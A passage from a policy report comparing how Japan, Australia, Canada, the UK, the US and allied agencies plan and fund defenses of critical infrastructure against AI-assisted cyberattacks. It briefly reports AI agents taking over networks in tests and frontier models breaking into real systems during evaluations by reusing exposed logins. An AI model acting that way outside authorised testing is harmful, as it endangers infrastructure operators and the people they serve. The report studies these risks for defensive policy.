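Accounts differ on how far officers may go. The Asia Pacific Foundation describes them as disabling foreign servers. A specialist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Securing Japan from Online Attacks* says countermeasures must not cause physical damage or stop the target system from functioning. Both accounts would be true if officers removed the attackers' program and left the rest of the server running. This matters because the owner of a hijacked server is often another victim, and a hospital might be using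 the same machine.

#### When it starts

Japan's cabinet decided on March 17, 2026, that active cyber defense operations would begin on October 1, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* expected the power to act against servers to take effect within a year and a half of the law's passage, but the monitoring of communications to take up to two and a half years. For the first year or so, officials may therefore have to find their targets mainly through reports from companies and intelligence from allies.

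Japan set up its National Cybersecurity Office in July 2025 to coordinate this work. It also planned a council of officials and companies, modeled partly on CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

#### What AI changes

AI could help Japanese officials pick out an attack from enormous amounts of traffic data, but it also gives them less time to respond. As the Zero Energy tests showed, an AI agent can take over a network within hours, so a panel that needed a day to approve an operation could be too late to save the first victim. Attackers can also use AI agents to move to a new server soon after losing the old one.

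The power is still useful against a criminal group that attacks many targets from the same servers, because deleting the group's program protects every target, including small clinics that don't know about the law.

#### Objections

The main domestic objection concerns privacy, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Jiji Press reports that the government will monitor communications within Japan as well as those that cross its borders, but The Express Tribune and Cybersecurity Help report that domestic communications are excluded. The difference could arise because equipment that monitors international cables may pick up some domestic traffic before it is filtered out. If the government wants public trust, it should state clearly whether it will monitor domestic communications.

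Opposition parties also feared that police would use the data in ordinary criminal cases. Supporters of the law added a resolution demanding that officials use the data only for cyber defense.

Acting on foreign servers carries diplomatic risks too. A government may object if it finds that Japanese police have accessed a computer on its territory, even if that computer was being used to attack a Japanese railway. The risk is greatest where Japan cannot ask for permission first, for instance because the host government is behind the attack.

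### Australia's Horizon 2

Australia's cyber strategy runs from 2023 to 2030 in three phases. The Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) covers the second, from 2026 to 2028. It contains 19 actions and 64 initiatives under 12 lead agencies, according to the department's fact sheet, *Horizon 2 of the 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy*. Cyber Daily's *Tony Burke announces ‘new program of work’ under Horizon 2* (2026) reports that the government announced the plan in June 2026 with A$89.3 million in funding over four years. Every initiative has a lead agency, but few have their own deadline.

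The plan treats AI mainly as something that helps criminals. It cites a finding that attackers used AI in 16% of data breaches in 2024, a figure from well before models could take over a company's network without help. Its initiatives on AI are mostly about understanding the problem:

- Home Affairs will check whether the government's crisis plans would work in a major AI incident.
- It will encourage infrastructure operators to share more information about AI incidents, using existing forums.
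- It will lead a working group on AI for ministers from the Five Eyes countries.

These are reasonable things to do, but none of them gives a water company an AI tool or tells it how to use one.

#### Blocking attacks before they arrive

Australia's most promising idea for weak operators is to have telecommunications companies and others "upstream" of their customers block malicious traffic at scale, which does not depend on AI. The government wants this blocking to protect people who cannot protect themselves. If a telecommunications company blocks a criminal group's web domain, the group loses one way into every small business on that network, and none of those businesses has to install anything. So far the government has promised to identify a voluntary pilot and work out whether it needs new legislation.

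Home Affairs also plans a public statement on what companies may legally do to defend themselves. It could clarify how far a company's AI may trace an attack into someone else's network, which is still unclear in the UK.

The department is designing a simple security standard called CyberSmart for small and medium businesses. A business that meets it can show customers a "trust mark". The government plans to use its own purchasing and its infrastructure law to spread the standard through supply chains, so a small company that maintains software for a power station might eventually need a certificate to keep its contract.

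#### Stricter rules for infrastructure

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 already requires operators to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Stricter rules on managing risk took effect on June 10, 2026, and operators have 12 or 24 months to comply, depending on the requirement (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *Security of Critical Infrastructure*). The rules cover sectors including water, electricity, gas, liquid fuel and freight (Gliddon, 2026, *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*).

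The government is considering a larger rewrite of the act and took comments on it until July 31, 2026. Allens' *SoCI Act 2.0* (2026) warned that many organizations would not know whether the new version covered them until officials had settled the detailed rules. That uncertainty gives operators a good excuse to postpone spending on security.

### Canada's strategy and its new law

*Canada's National Cyber Security Strategy*, published by Public Safety Canada in 2025, has three pillars: working with partners, building up the Canadian security industry, and detecting and disrupting attackers. The government promised a series of action plans on particular issues rather than a single fixed plan. It plans to develop them with companies, provinces and Indigenous communities through a new body, the Canadian Cyber Defence Collective.

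According to the strategy, Canada can already use AI and automation to respond to threats. The strategy funds a data center at the University of New Brunswick for identifying attackers, and the center will also train specialists in AI and cybersecurity. The government also promises to publish advice on the threats that language models pose. These measures give infrastructure operators little they could act on.

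In April 2026, Canada's cyber agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, launched CIREN (Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation). Digital Watch's *Canada’s cyber resilience plan targets AI-driven threats to critical infrastructure* describes it as preparing organizations for severe disruptions, from the first response to long-term recovery. The Centre's *Cyber Centre launches new initiative to help Canada’s critical infrastructure prepare* (2026) cites the increasing speed and reach of AI-assisted attacks as one reason for the initiative.

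The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said in a June statement that it would help organizations find and reduce vulnerabilities faster and assess new AI abilities that could strengthen Canada's defenses. By then it had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026). In its guidance, *Frontier artificial intelligence*, the centre tells organizations to assume that attackers with AI may exploit flaws much faster than vendors can publish fixes.

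#### The Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act

Canada's infrastructure bill, C-8, became law in June 2026. The bill's powers over telecommunications networks took effect immediately, while the rest, a new act on critical computer systems, will take effect gradually (Government of Canada, 2026).

Under the Government of Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026), operators that the government designates will have to do several things:

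- set up a cybersecurity program within 90 days and review it regularly
- deal with risks from suppliers as soon as they identify them
- report incidents within a period that regulations will set, of no more than 72 hours
- obey any order from the cabinet to take specific measures to protect a critical system

The last duty is the strongest. The cabinet could, for example, order a pipeline company to disconnect a control system within a day. The cabinet must first consider the effect on customers, public safety, privacy and the company's finances, and it must notify two oversight bodies within 90 days. The operator may reveal that it received the order only as far as needed to comply. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about a weakness, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government is using the power well.

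As of late June, the act was not in force. According to Éloïse Gratton's *Canada’s Bill C-8*, it needs a cabinet order to take effect and detailed regulations to work.

The act will also probably not cover most hospitals and town water systems, which are among the weakest operators, because they answer to provinces or municipalities. It covers finance, telecommunications, energy and transport, and the government can add other services only if they fall under the federal parliament's authority.

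### Joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for operators who want to use AI with the computers that control pumps, turbines and other physical machinery. CISA and Australia's cyber security center wrote it together. Agencies from the UK, Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands also took part, but none from Japan did.

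Its four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, check whether AI suits the job, set rules for responsibility and testing, and keep people in charge and safety mechanisms in place.

#### Which AI belongs where

The guidance uses a standard diagram of industrial networks that runs from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (office computers). Small predictive models usually work at the lower levels, and large language models at the top, where they may analyze data exported from below.

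At a water company, a simple model near a pump might learn the pump's normal vibration and warn staff when a bearing starts to fail. A language model in the office might use a year of maintenance reports to suggest which pumps to replace. Because language models can invent plausible falsehoods, the agencies say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

#### Keeping an attacker out of the pumps

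Connecting an AI system to machinery can give attackers a new way in. The agencies therefore recommend a "push-based" design, in which the control network sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no permanent connection back. If criminals took over the water company's AI, they could read data about the pumps but could not reach the pumps through that link.

They also advise operators to limit how far AI may control machinery without a person involved, and to make sure equipment can return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. They recommend that staff practice running the equipment without AI and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors, or even by listening to the machine.

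The agencies give false alarms a good deal of attention because they can themselves cause accidents. Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 harmless events a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would receive 1,000 false alarms a day and might well stop reading them before a real intruder appeared. The agencies recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events, which is much more useful to an operator than a vendor's accuracy figure.

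Operators should also ask suppliers whether AI features work without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can turn them off. A town utility has little bargaining power with a large equipment maker, so this advice would work better if many utilities made the same demands jointly.

#### Does the advice still hold?

The agencies published the guidance four months before the announcement of Mythos Preview, and models have become much more capable since. The unreliability of AI is now a weaker reason for caution, but the other reasons largely remain. An operator may still be unable to explain why a model made a decision, or to prove to a safety inspector that it will behave the same way next time.

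The guidance is also in tension with Cyber Shield. The NCSC helped write the guidance, which calls for human involvement when AI controls industrial equipment, but seven months later it proposed agents that might act without asking anyone. The two are compatible if the agents work mostly on office networks and ask for permission before controlling industrial equipment.

#### Later joint advice

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) recommended five steps: connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. They also told organizations to use AI to find vulnerabilities, detect unusual behavior and respond faster, since attackers were already using it.

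Further guidance, which Canada's center publishes as *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, warns that AI agents' ability to act on their own across connected tools and data brings serious security risks, including to critical infrastructure.

### Legal duties or voluntary cooperation?

All of this joint advice is voluntary. The binding rules come from each government's own laws:

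| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Operators in 18 sectors, from energy and health to food | Manage cyber risks, and prevent and limit incidents | In force, but unevenly applied |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Report exploited flaws, and later build and maintain products securely | Reporting since September 2026, most of the rest from December 2027 |
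| Japan: 2025 laws | Operators of critical infrastructure | Report breaches | Starting in stages, 2026 to 2027 |
| Australia: 2018 act and 2026 rules | Operators in areas such as water, power and freight | Manage risks and report incidents | Stricter rules began in June 2026, with up to two years to comply |
| Canada: Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act | Designated operators in four federally regulated sectors | Run a security program, report incidents and obey cabinet orders | Passed, but not in force in June 2026 |

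The best argument for legal duties is that voluntary help mostly reaches organizations that are already paying attention. The Five Eyes agency heads admitted that their five steps "are not new". An operator that has ignored the same advice for ten years is unlikely to follow it because of one more statement, but its security manager can show the board a legal duty.

Voluntary cooperation is much faster than legislation, though. The Five Eyes statement came out less than three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. By contrast, Canada budgeted for its new framework in 2019 and passed the law in 2026, and operators still had no duties under it at the start of that summer. Companies can also be more open when they cooperate voluntarily, because a company that fears a fine may tell its regulator as little as the law allows.

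Speed matters less for rules that stay useful whatever attackers do, such as a duty to manage risk. A law that required a particular AI tool would probably go out of date when a new model appeared. That may be why these laws focus on general duties instead of requiring operators to defend themselves with AI.

Reporting deadlines mainly help potential future victims, provided officials quickly turn each report into a warning and the recipients act on it.

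Legal duties also tend to miss the weakest operators. The NIS2 Directive generally exempts small companies, and Canada's act will probably leave out town water systems. These limits are understandable, because a utility with one IT employee could spend most of that person's time on compliance reports.

Some of these plans shift work from small operators to organizations better able to do it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for fixing their products, Australia wants telecommunications companies to block attacks upstream, and Japan's police can remove an attacker's program at its source. A small utility benefits from all three without having to do much. But the EU's design rules apply mainly to products that reach the market from December 2027, and a pump controller may stay in service for 20 years or more, so older equipment will remain a problem for a long time.

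For that equipment, a light legal requirement and free practical help would probably do the most good. A government could require every water system, however small, to let an approved team scan its network once a year, and could pay the team to help fix the worst vulnerabilities. The EU already has much of what it would need, because member countries can use the Cybersecurity Reserve to bring in private specialists both before and after an attack.

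## How much money and staff stand behind the plans?

In October 2026 the UK announced £130 million for two AI cyber defense projects. The US has not identified any money for its main new measures, and the Trump administration has asked Congress to cut CISA, the agency responsible for several of them. Congress made the first round of cuts smaller and has not decided on the second. CISA has started hiring again.

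### The sums so far

Neither an announcement nor a US president's budget request guarantees funding. US agencies can spend money once Congress appropriates it by law. The US fiscal year starts on October 1, so fiscal 2027 has already begun.

| Program | Amount | Period | New or redirected | Status | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: cyber actions in the 2025 AI Action Plan | None given | None | Existing budgets | No budget | Eight actions, including the AI-ISAC |
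| US: Executive Order 14409, including Gold Eagle | None given | None | Existing budgets | No budget of its own | A clearinghouse, and security tools for small operators |
| US: CISA | Nearly $2.6 billion | Fiscal 2026 | About $300 million less than before | Appropriated | All of the agency's work |
| US: critical posts at CISA | $20 million | Fiscal 2026 | Unclear | Appropriated | Staff to counter threats from China |
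| US: CISA | $2.49 billion | Fiscal 2027 | A cut | Requested | All of the agency's work |
| US: CISA | $2.4 billion | Fiscal 2027 | A cut | In a House bill | All of the agency's work |
| US: CISA's core functions | $100 million | Fiscal 2027 | Redirected | In the same House bill | Existing work |
| UK: Cyber Shield | £60 million | Not given | Presented as new | Announced | AI agents, and a fund for British companies |
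| UK: NERV Centre | £70 million | Not given | Presented as new | Announced | AI tools to find vulnerabilities |
| UK: AISI | £120 million | Not given | Additional | Announced | Research and testing on AI, only partly about cyber |
| UK: cyber resilience | £90 million | Three years | Additional, through existing schemes | Announced | Ordinary security, including for small firms |
| Australia: Horizon 2 | A$89.3 million | Four years | Unclear | Announced | 64 initiatives, few of them about AI |

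Only the money for Cyber Shield and NERV is specifically for defending with AI. The EU, Japan and Canada probably spend money on this too, but they are missing because their plans mix AI with other security work, which makes the AI spending hard to separate out.

### American measures without budgets

The 2025 plan proposed no new spending, and the 2026 order relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is therefore unclear who will pay for the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse or for the security tools that states and local authorities are supposed to get. The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for it.

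The missing budget request is weak evidence of indifference, because the White House sent its budget to Congress in April, before the president signed the order in June. But Gold Eagle has to draw its staff from other jobs. A clearinghouse can manage this with existing staff and the VINCE platform. The order's promise to rural hospitals and local utilities is much harder to keep, since an agency cannot equip thousands of organizations out of spare funds.

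### CISA's budget and staff

| Fiscal year | What the president requested | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Not applicable | About $2.9 billion, with about 3,732 funded positions |
| 2026 | Nearly $500 million less, and 2,649 positions | Nearly $2.6 billion, and an instruction to keep enough staff |
| 2027 | $2.49 billion and 2,865 positions | Unfinished, with $2.4 billion in the House bill |

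The figures for May 2025 and the first request come from Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Congress agreed to about three fifths of the proposed cut, according to the amounts in Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) reports that lawmakers also told CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties. The $20 million for critical posts comes from a House Appropriations Committee summary.

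Many CISA employees had left before Congress gave that instruction. Axios reported in May 2026 that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts.

The fiscal 2026 money also arrived seven months late. A dispute over immigration enforcement shut down DHS, CISA's parent department, from February 14 to April 30, 2026, so it had no regular funding when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that DHS had lost about 8% of its workforce over the government shutdowns, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*.

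#### Positions and people

A funded position is a job the budget can pay for, whether or not anyone holds it. The fiscal 2027 request would remove 867 positions and leave 2,865, so it started from 3,732, the same number as in May 2025. That total still included the positions of the third of the staff who had gone.

AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology professionals, also expresses the same proposed cut as 766 full-time equivalents. Two half-time employees count as one full-time equivalent.

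CISA can hire while its budget shrinks partly because it has fewer employees than positions. Even if every position had been filled at the start of 2025, losing a third of the staff would have left about 2,500 people. The budget request would still allow more than 300 hires, about the number CISA was planning in May. The White House's larger November plan, for more than 600 hires in total, might not fit under the requested limit unless other employees leave.

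#### Is the cut $707 million, $386 million or about $100 million?

The number that most headlines used, $707 million, came from a budget summary that the White House released in early April. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* noted at the time that another budget document suggested a smaller figure. The main estimates measure different things:

- **About $700 million** is the total for the programs that the administration wants to eliminate or reduce. According to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026), transfers and other adjustments bring the net cut down to about $360 million.
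- **$386 million** is the net reduction that Cybersecurity Dive took from CISA's detailed request. It implies a starting point of almost $2.9 billion, close to the 2025 budget.
- **About $100 million** is the difference between the $2.49 billion request and the nearly $2.6 billion that Congress provided for fiscal 2026.

DHS did not yet have its 2026 appropriation when the White House prepared the request, so the baseline for CISA's cuts was uncertain. SC Media's *CISA to get significant budget cuts under Trump's fiscal 2027 budget* suggests this as a reason for the conflicting figures. The $707 million figure is the best guide to how much existing work CISA would lose, and the $100 million figure is the year-over-year drop in its total budget.

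#### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 Homeland Security funding bill 34 to 27 on June 11, 2026. Republicans said the draft gave CISA $2.4 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) puts the cut to CISA's budget at more than $250 million.

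The House's fiscal 2027 homeland security bill would give CISA $2.4 billion, slightly less than the president requested. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the bill also moves $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core work, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*. It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion already includes this money.

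The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Homeland Security bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. DiMolfetta reports that Congress had passed a stopgap funding bill in September, which also extended the National Cybersecurity Protection System that defends federal networks. Stopgap bills usually continue the previous year's spending, so the delay has probably protected CISA from the new cuts for now, but it also makes it hard for the agency to plan ahead.

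### What CISA would stop doing

Some of the proposed cuts would not weaken cyber defense much. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 301 of the positions to be cut were already vacant and that 223 belong to a chemical plant inspection program that has lost its legal authority. Together these make up more than 500 positions, unless the two groups overlap.

Other cuts would directly affect the organizations that most need help:

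- CISA's regional operations would lose $42 million, including 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities improve their security.
- The team that assesses critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities would lose $19.3 million. CISA expected this to reduce its assessments by about 60%, or up to 240 penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in).
- Training for partners would lose $45 million. CISA said it would direct people to other free courses.
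- CyberSentry, a program that manages sensors for detecting intruders on infrastructure networks, would lose 75% of its funding. CISA said better technology would let it spend less.
- The division that manages CISA's outside partnerships would close. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that 120 of its 145 positions would disappear.

CISA would also stop developing a program of shared security services for critical infrastructure. Small utilities are the obvious beneficiaries, since few could afford a full security team of their own.

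The request would also add 137 positions that CISA considers critical and $66 million for equipment and software to monitor federal networks. It would pay for 50 junior coordinators to assist CISA's existing representatives in the states, and three coordinators for US territories. The coordinators could take over some of the field advisers' work, but junior staff in state capitals would be a poor substitute for experienced advisers who can visit sites such as pumping stations.

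### Does CISA need to be this big?

The administration wants CISA to focus on protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. According to CyberMaterial's *White House slashes CISA funding*, the administration argues that the agency put self-promotion and censorship ahead of security, and that bad management may have endangered national systems. It also wants to close international offices and programs it considers redundant.

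The censorship charge goes back to CISA's work with technology companies on misinformation during the 2020 election. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with its former director, Chris Krebs, who said that election was secure.

The budget request gives more practical reasons for particular cuts. It treats school safety and bombing prevention as state responsibilities. CISA also expects to use better contracts to recover about $29 million from two partnership programs.

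These practical reasons for the cuts are stronger than the complaint about censorship. Paying for inspectors who have no power to inspect achieves little, and deleting a position that has been vacant for a year does no immediate harm. The censorship complaint justifies very little of the reduction, because CISA's election security program has only 14 people. Cutting penetration tests for power and water companies also conflicts with the stated aim of focusing on critical infrastructure.

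Critics say the cuts came at the worst possible time. Senator Gary Peters told Axios that "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership" endangered the country. An industry source said companies no longer knew whom at the agency to give threat intelligence to. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it was not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos Preview.

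Some experts doubted that CISA was protecting infrastructure effectively even before the cuts. If they are right, restoring its old budget would not be enough, and the agency would also need to change how it works. Still, 240 fewer tests seem unlikely to make it more effective.

The administration has since accepted part of the critics' argument. Mullin said DHS plans to rebuild portions of CISA, and in November the White House exempted the agency from hiring limits. New employees will need time to learn the job and to win back the trust of companies that used to deal with their predecessors.

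### State and local grants

The federal government helps states and towns pay for cybersecurity through the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. In January 2026, Congress's spending agreement extended the program only until the fiscal year ended in September. SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation* mentions a renewal until 2033 but treats the program's future as unresolved.

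A town can use a grant to buy a firewall or replace an old server, but short extensions of the program make it risky to hire a security specialist whose salary depends on Congress renewing it every year. MS-ISAC, the threat-sharing center that serves local governments, has also lost its federal funding, so those governments may have to pay for services they used to get free.

### What is in the UK's £130 million?

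HM Treasury announced the money on October 24, 2026, as two separate items:

- **£60 million for Cyber Shield**, of which £25 million is for the challenge fund for British companies. That leaves £35 million for everything else, including the preparatory work on a regulatory sandbox.
- **£70 million for the NERV Centre**, which the announcement does not break down.

The same package contains £120 million for AISI and £165 million for protection against biological threats. AISI's money will pay for research on many kinds of AI risk, so adding it to the cyber total would be misleading.

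Neither the Treasury's announcement nor Stan's breakdown of it gives a period for the £130 million. Cyber Shield's £60 million would be a serious start on a hard engineering problem if it covered one year, but if it has to last until GCHQ's target date in 2031, it comes to £12 million a year for a system meant to protect the whole country's critical infrastructure. The money could also be a first installment, because the government plans a spending review in 2027.

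The Treasury presents both items as new investment. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published four days later, says that all of the Budget's policies are "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031–32. This means the government has found room for them in its overall finances, but a department could still have to give up other work to pay for its share.

### What is in the £90 million?

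Jarvis did not say in the April speech what period this money covers, but a press release from the same day, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, gives it as three years. The government will spend the money through existing schemes run by the science department and the NCSC.

The press release is inconsistent about who benefits from the £90 million. Its summary says the money will strengthen small and medium-sized businesses, but the full text says it will improve cyber resilience "including amongst" them, so these businesses may get only part of it.

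None of the £90 million is specifically for AI. It may still do more against AI-assisted attacks over the next three years than Cyber Shield will, because attackers mostly use known weaknesses that basic security can fix.

### Comparing British and American money

A £90 million promise over three years and a $42 million cut in one year are hard to compare as they stand. The steps below put both governments' changes in help for ordinary organizations into dollars per year:

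1. **Find an exchange rate.** Galbraith gives £130 million as $170 million, so a pound is worth about $1.31.
2. **Divide by the number of years.** £90 million over three years is £30 million a year.
3. **Convert.** £30 million at $1.31 is about $39 million a year.
4. **Find the American equivalent.** CISA's regional operations would lose $42 million and its infrastructure assessments $19.3 million, which makes about $61 million a year.

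The Trump administration proposed to cut more from this kind of help each year than the UK promised to add. But the US has about five times as many people, so the American cut is about 18 cents per person, while the British increase is about 57 cents.

The comparison covers only changes in spending, and CISA may well spend more per person than the UK does even after a cut. The British money is also for businesses in general, while the American programs serve infrastructure operators and local governments.

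The £130 million cannot be converted to an annual figure in the same way, because that requires knowing how many years it covers. The annual figure would be $170 million if the money were spread over one year, about $57 million over three years, and about $34 million over five.

### What can a small utility afford?

Most of the announced money goes to government agencies and technology companies. Cyber Shield's challenge fund, for example, will help companies develop products that a town's water department may later have to buy. Even a precise annual spending figure would therefore not show whether the water department could defend itself.

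The sums are also small compared with the number of organizations that need help. CISA's request works out to about $80,000 per penetration test ($19.3 million divided by 240). At that price, the whole British package of $170 million would buy about 2,100 tests. That would cover one test each for about 4% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the US, with nothing left for hospitals or power companies.

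A test only identifies weaknesses. A small utility has to pay to fix them with money from its customers' water bills or the town's budget, which is also needed to fix leaking pipes. It has to pay wages every year and replace equipment every decade, but much of the government money is temporary.

AI should reduce some of these costs. The median Zero Energy attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a model could probably test a small network for far less than $80,000. Running defensive agents all year would cost more, but a town might still afford it. As finding weaknesses gets cheaper, a larger share of the utility's security spending will go to the people and equipment needed to fix them.

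For this reason, free in-person help can be worth more to a small utility than a much larger sum spent on developing new tools. One of the 71 field advisers could tell a water department, at no charge, which three problems to fix first. A government could show how much it was doing for small utilities by promising to test a certain number of them each year and pay for the most urgent repairs.

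## Do the plans try to favor defenders, and could their measures do it?

Most of the plans acknowledge that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and some aim to keep defenders ahead. None seems to propose a way to measure who is ahead. Several measures could still favor defenders, especially those that get software makers to remove flaws before attackers find them. But most of these measures work only if operators install patches much faster than they have in the past. Some governments also pursue policies that may help attackers.

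### What the governments want

The clearest statement of the goal comes from a British advisory post rather than a national strategy. In it, AISI and the NCSC described how organizations could prepare now to "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves. "Retain" implies that defenders already have one. The NCSC was less confident in its July plan for Cyber Shield, which warns of a growing risk of "advantage shifting towards the attacker", according to The Record.

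The European Commission thinks the shift has already begun. It wants defenders to gain enough experience with AI to "outpace attackers", but gives no figure for the current gap.

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies urge leaders to act swiftly "to remain ahead" in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Japan's government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package on AI and cybersecurity, in May 2026. It aims to keep the country secure as frontier models get better at cyber tasks, according to the health ministry (MHLW) summary *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. The Australian government calls frontier AI a dual-use challenge and warns of a "vulnerability storm" in an advisory, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*.

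The US documents focus more on national superiority. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) calls for AI agents that expand "network defense and disruption", so its goal is for the US to be better than its adversaries at attacking as well as defending.

| Document | AI useful to both sides? | Defender advantage as a goal? | Way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Partly: operators can "stay ahead" of threats | None |
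| US cyber strategy, March 2026 | Implied | No: superiority in both defense and offense | "Measures for success" mentioned, none listed |
| Japan's Project YATA-Shield, May 2026 | Implied | No: continued security as AI improves | None in the summary |
| Australian advisory, May 2026 | Yes | No: continued protection of government bodies | None known |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Implied | No: stronger systems and early access for defenders | None, only a classified test of AI models |
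| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | None |
| UK plan for Cyber Shield, July 2026 | Yes | Implied | None known |
| EU action plan, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | None |

The classified test in the US order, as published in the Federal Register, assesses how good a model is at cyber tasks. A high-scoring model could help or harm a hospital, depending on who has the model.

In March, SecurityWeek's *US Cyber Strategy Targets Adversaries, Critical Infrastructure, and Emerging Technologies* said performance metrics for agencies were expected to follow within months. It quoted Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who called the document "more a statement of intent than a classic strategy".

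#### Why a measure would help

A count of the flaws confirmed by Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse, would not show whether defenders were gaining on attackers, because the count would be the same whether or not hospitals installed the patches.

A better measure would be the share of vulnerable machines in each sector that are still unpatched when attackers first exploit a flaw. Governments could estimate this from internet scans and lists of exploited flaws such as CISA's catalog. The estimate would miss machines that outside scans cannot reach, but it would show whether hospitals were getting better at patching before attacks began while water companies were getting worse.

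AISI could add a second measure by testing the same simulated network with and without AI defenders. Its published tests have mostly measured what an attacker can do when nobody responds.

The 2025 US plan, as reproduced by AGORA, recommends national efforts to measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The government could easily have included the task of defending a hospital or power company's network.

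### Does AI favor attackers to begin with?

In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker's AI agent can fail many times and try again, and it gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact. According to Martin, Chismon thinks defensive work often has no such signal, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

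The British think tank RUSI cites a more reassuring precedent. In the 2000s, tools such as Metasploit automated parts of hacking and caused similar fears. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also made them part of their normal security testing.

A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly why he thought such precedents might fail. He thinks cyberspace has seen a lot of harm but no catastrophe partly because people can normally use advanced code for good as well as harm, and he thinks AI puts this in doubt. He was most worried about powerful tools reaching new attackers.

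His worry seems justified for small operators. The older tools needed a skilled user, which limited the number of attackers. Frontier models supply much of that skill, but they don't make it easier for a hospital to shut down a ward's computers for an update. RUSI's precedent is more convincing for banks and technology companies, which have the staff to use new tools as soon as they appear.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attacks may have risen later than patching because defenders got the best tools first, or because criminals were slow to change a business that was already profitable.

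### How fast do attackers exploit flaws, and how fast do operators patch them?

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023.

Operators have been much slower. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities once patches were available. Its 2025 report found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the equipment that lets staff log in from home, over the year. The median time to fix them was 32 days.

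The two companies used different samples, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. Both also concentrated on flaws that attackers had used, a small share of all published flaws. The figures still show that attackers were well ahead on the flaws that mattered most, even before Mythos Preview.

Officials now expect attackers to move even faster. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours. The NCSC said that AI can cut the time needed to explore a target and find its weaknesses from weeks to minutes. Unlike Mandiant's measurements of actual attacks, these statements are about what attackers can do.

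Even the fastest patching will not stop every intruder. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### A head start with strong models

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how many machines have the patches when it ends.

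Take 10,000 machines with the same flaw, and assume that:

- The software's maker finds the flaw and publishes a patch on the first day of early access.
- Operators patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days.
- Attackers cannot exploit the flaw until the model's general release.

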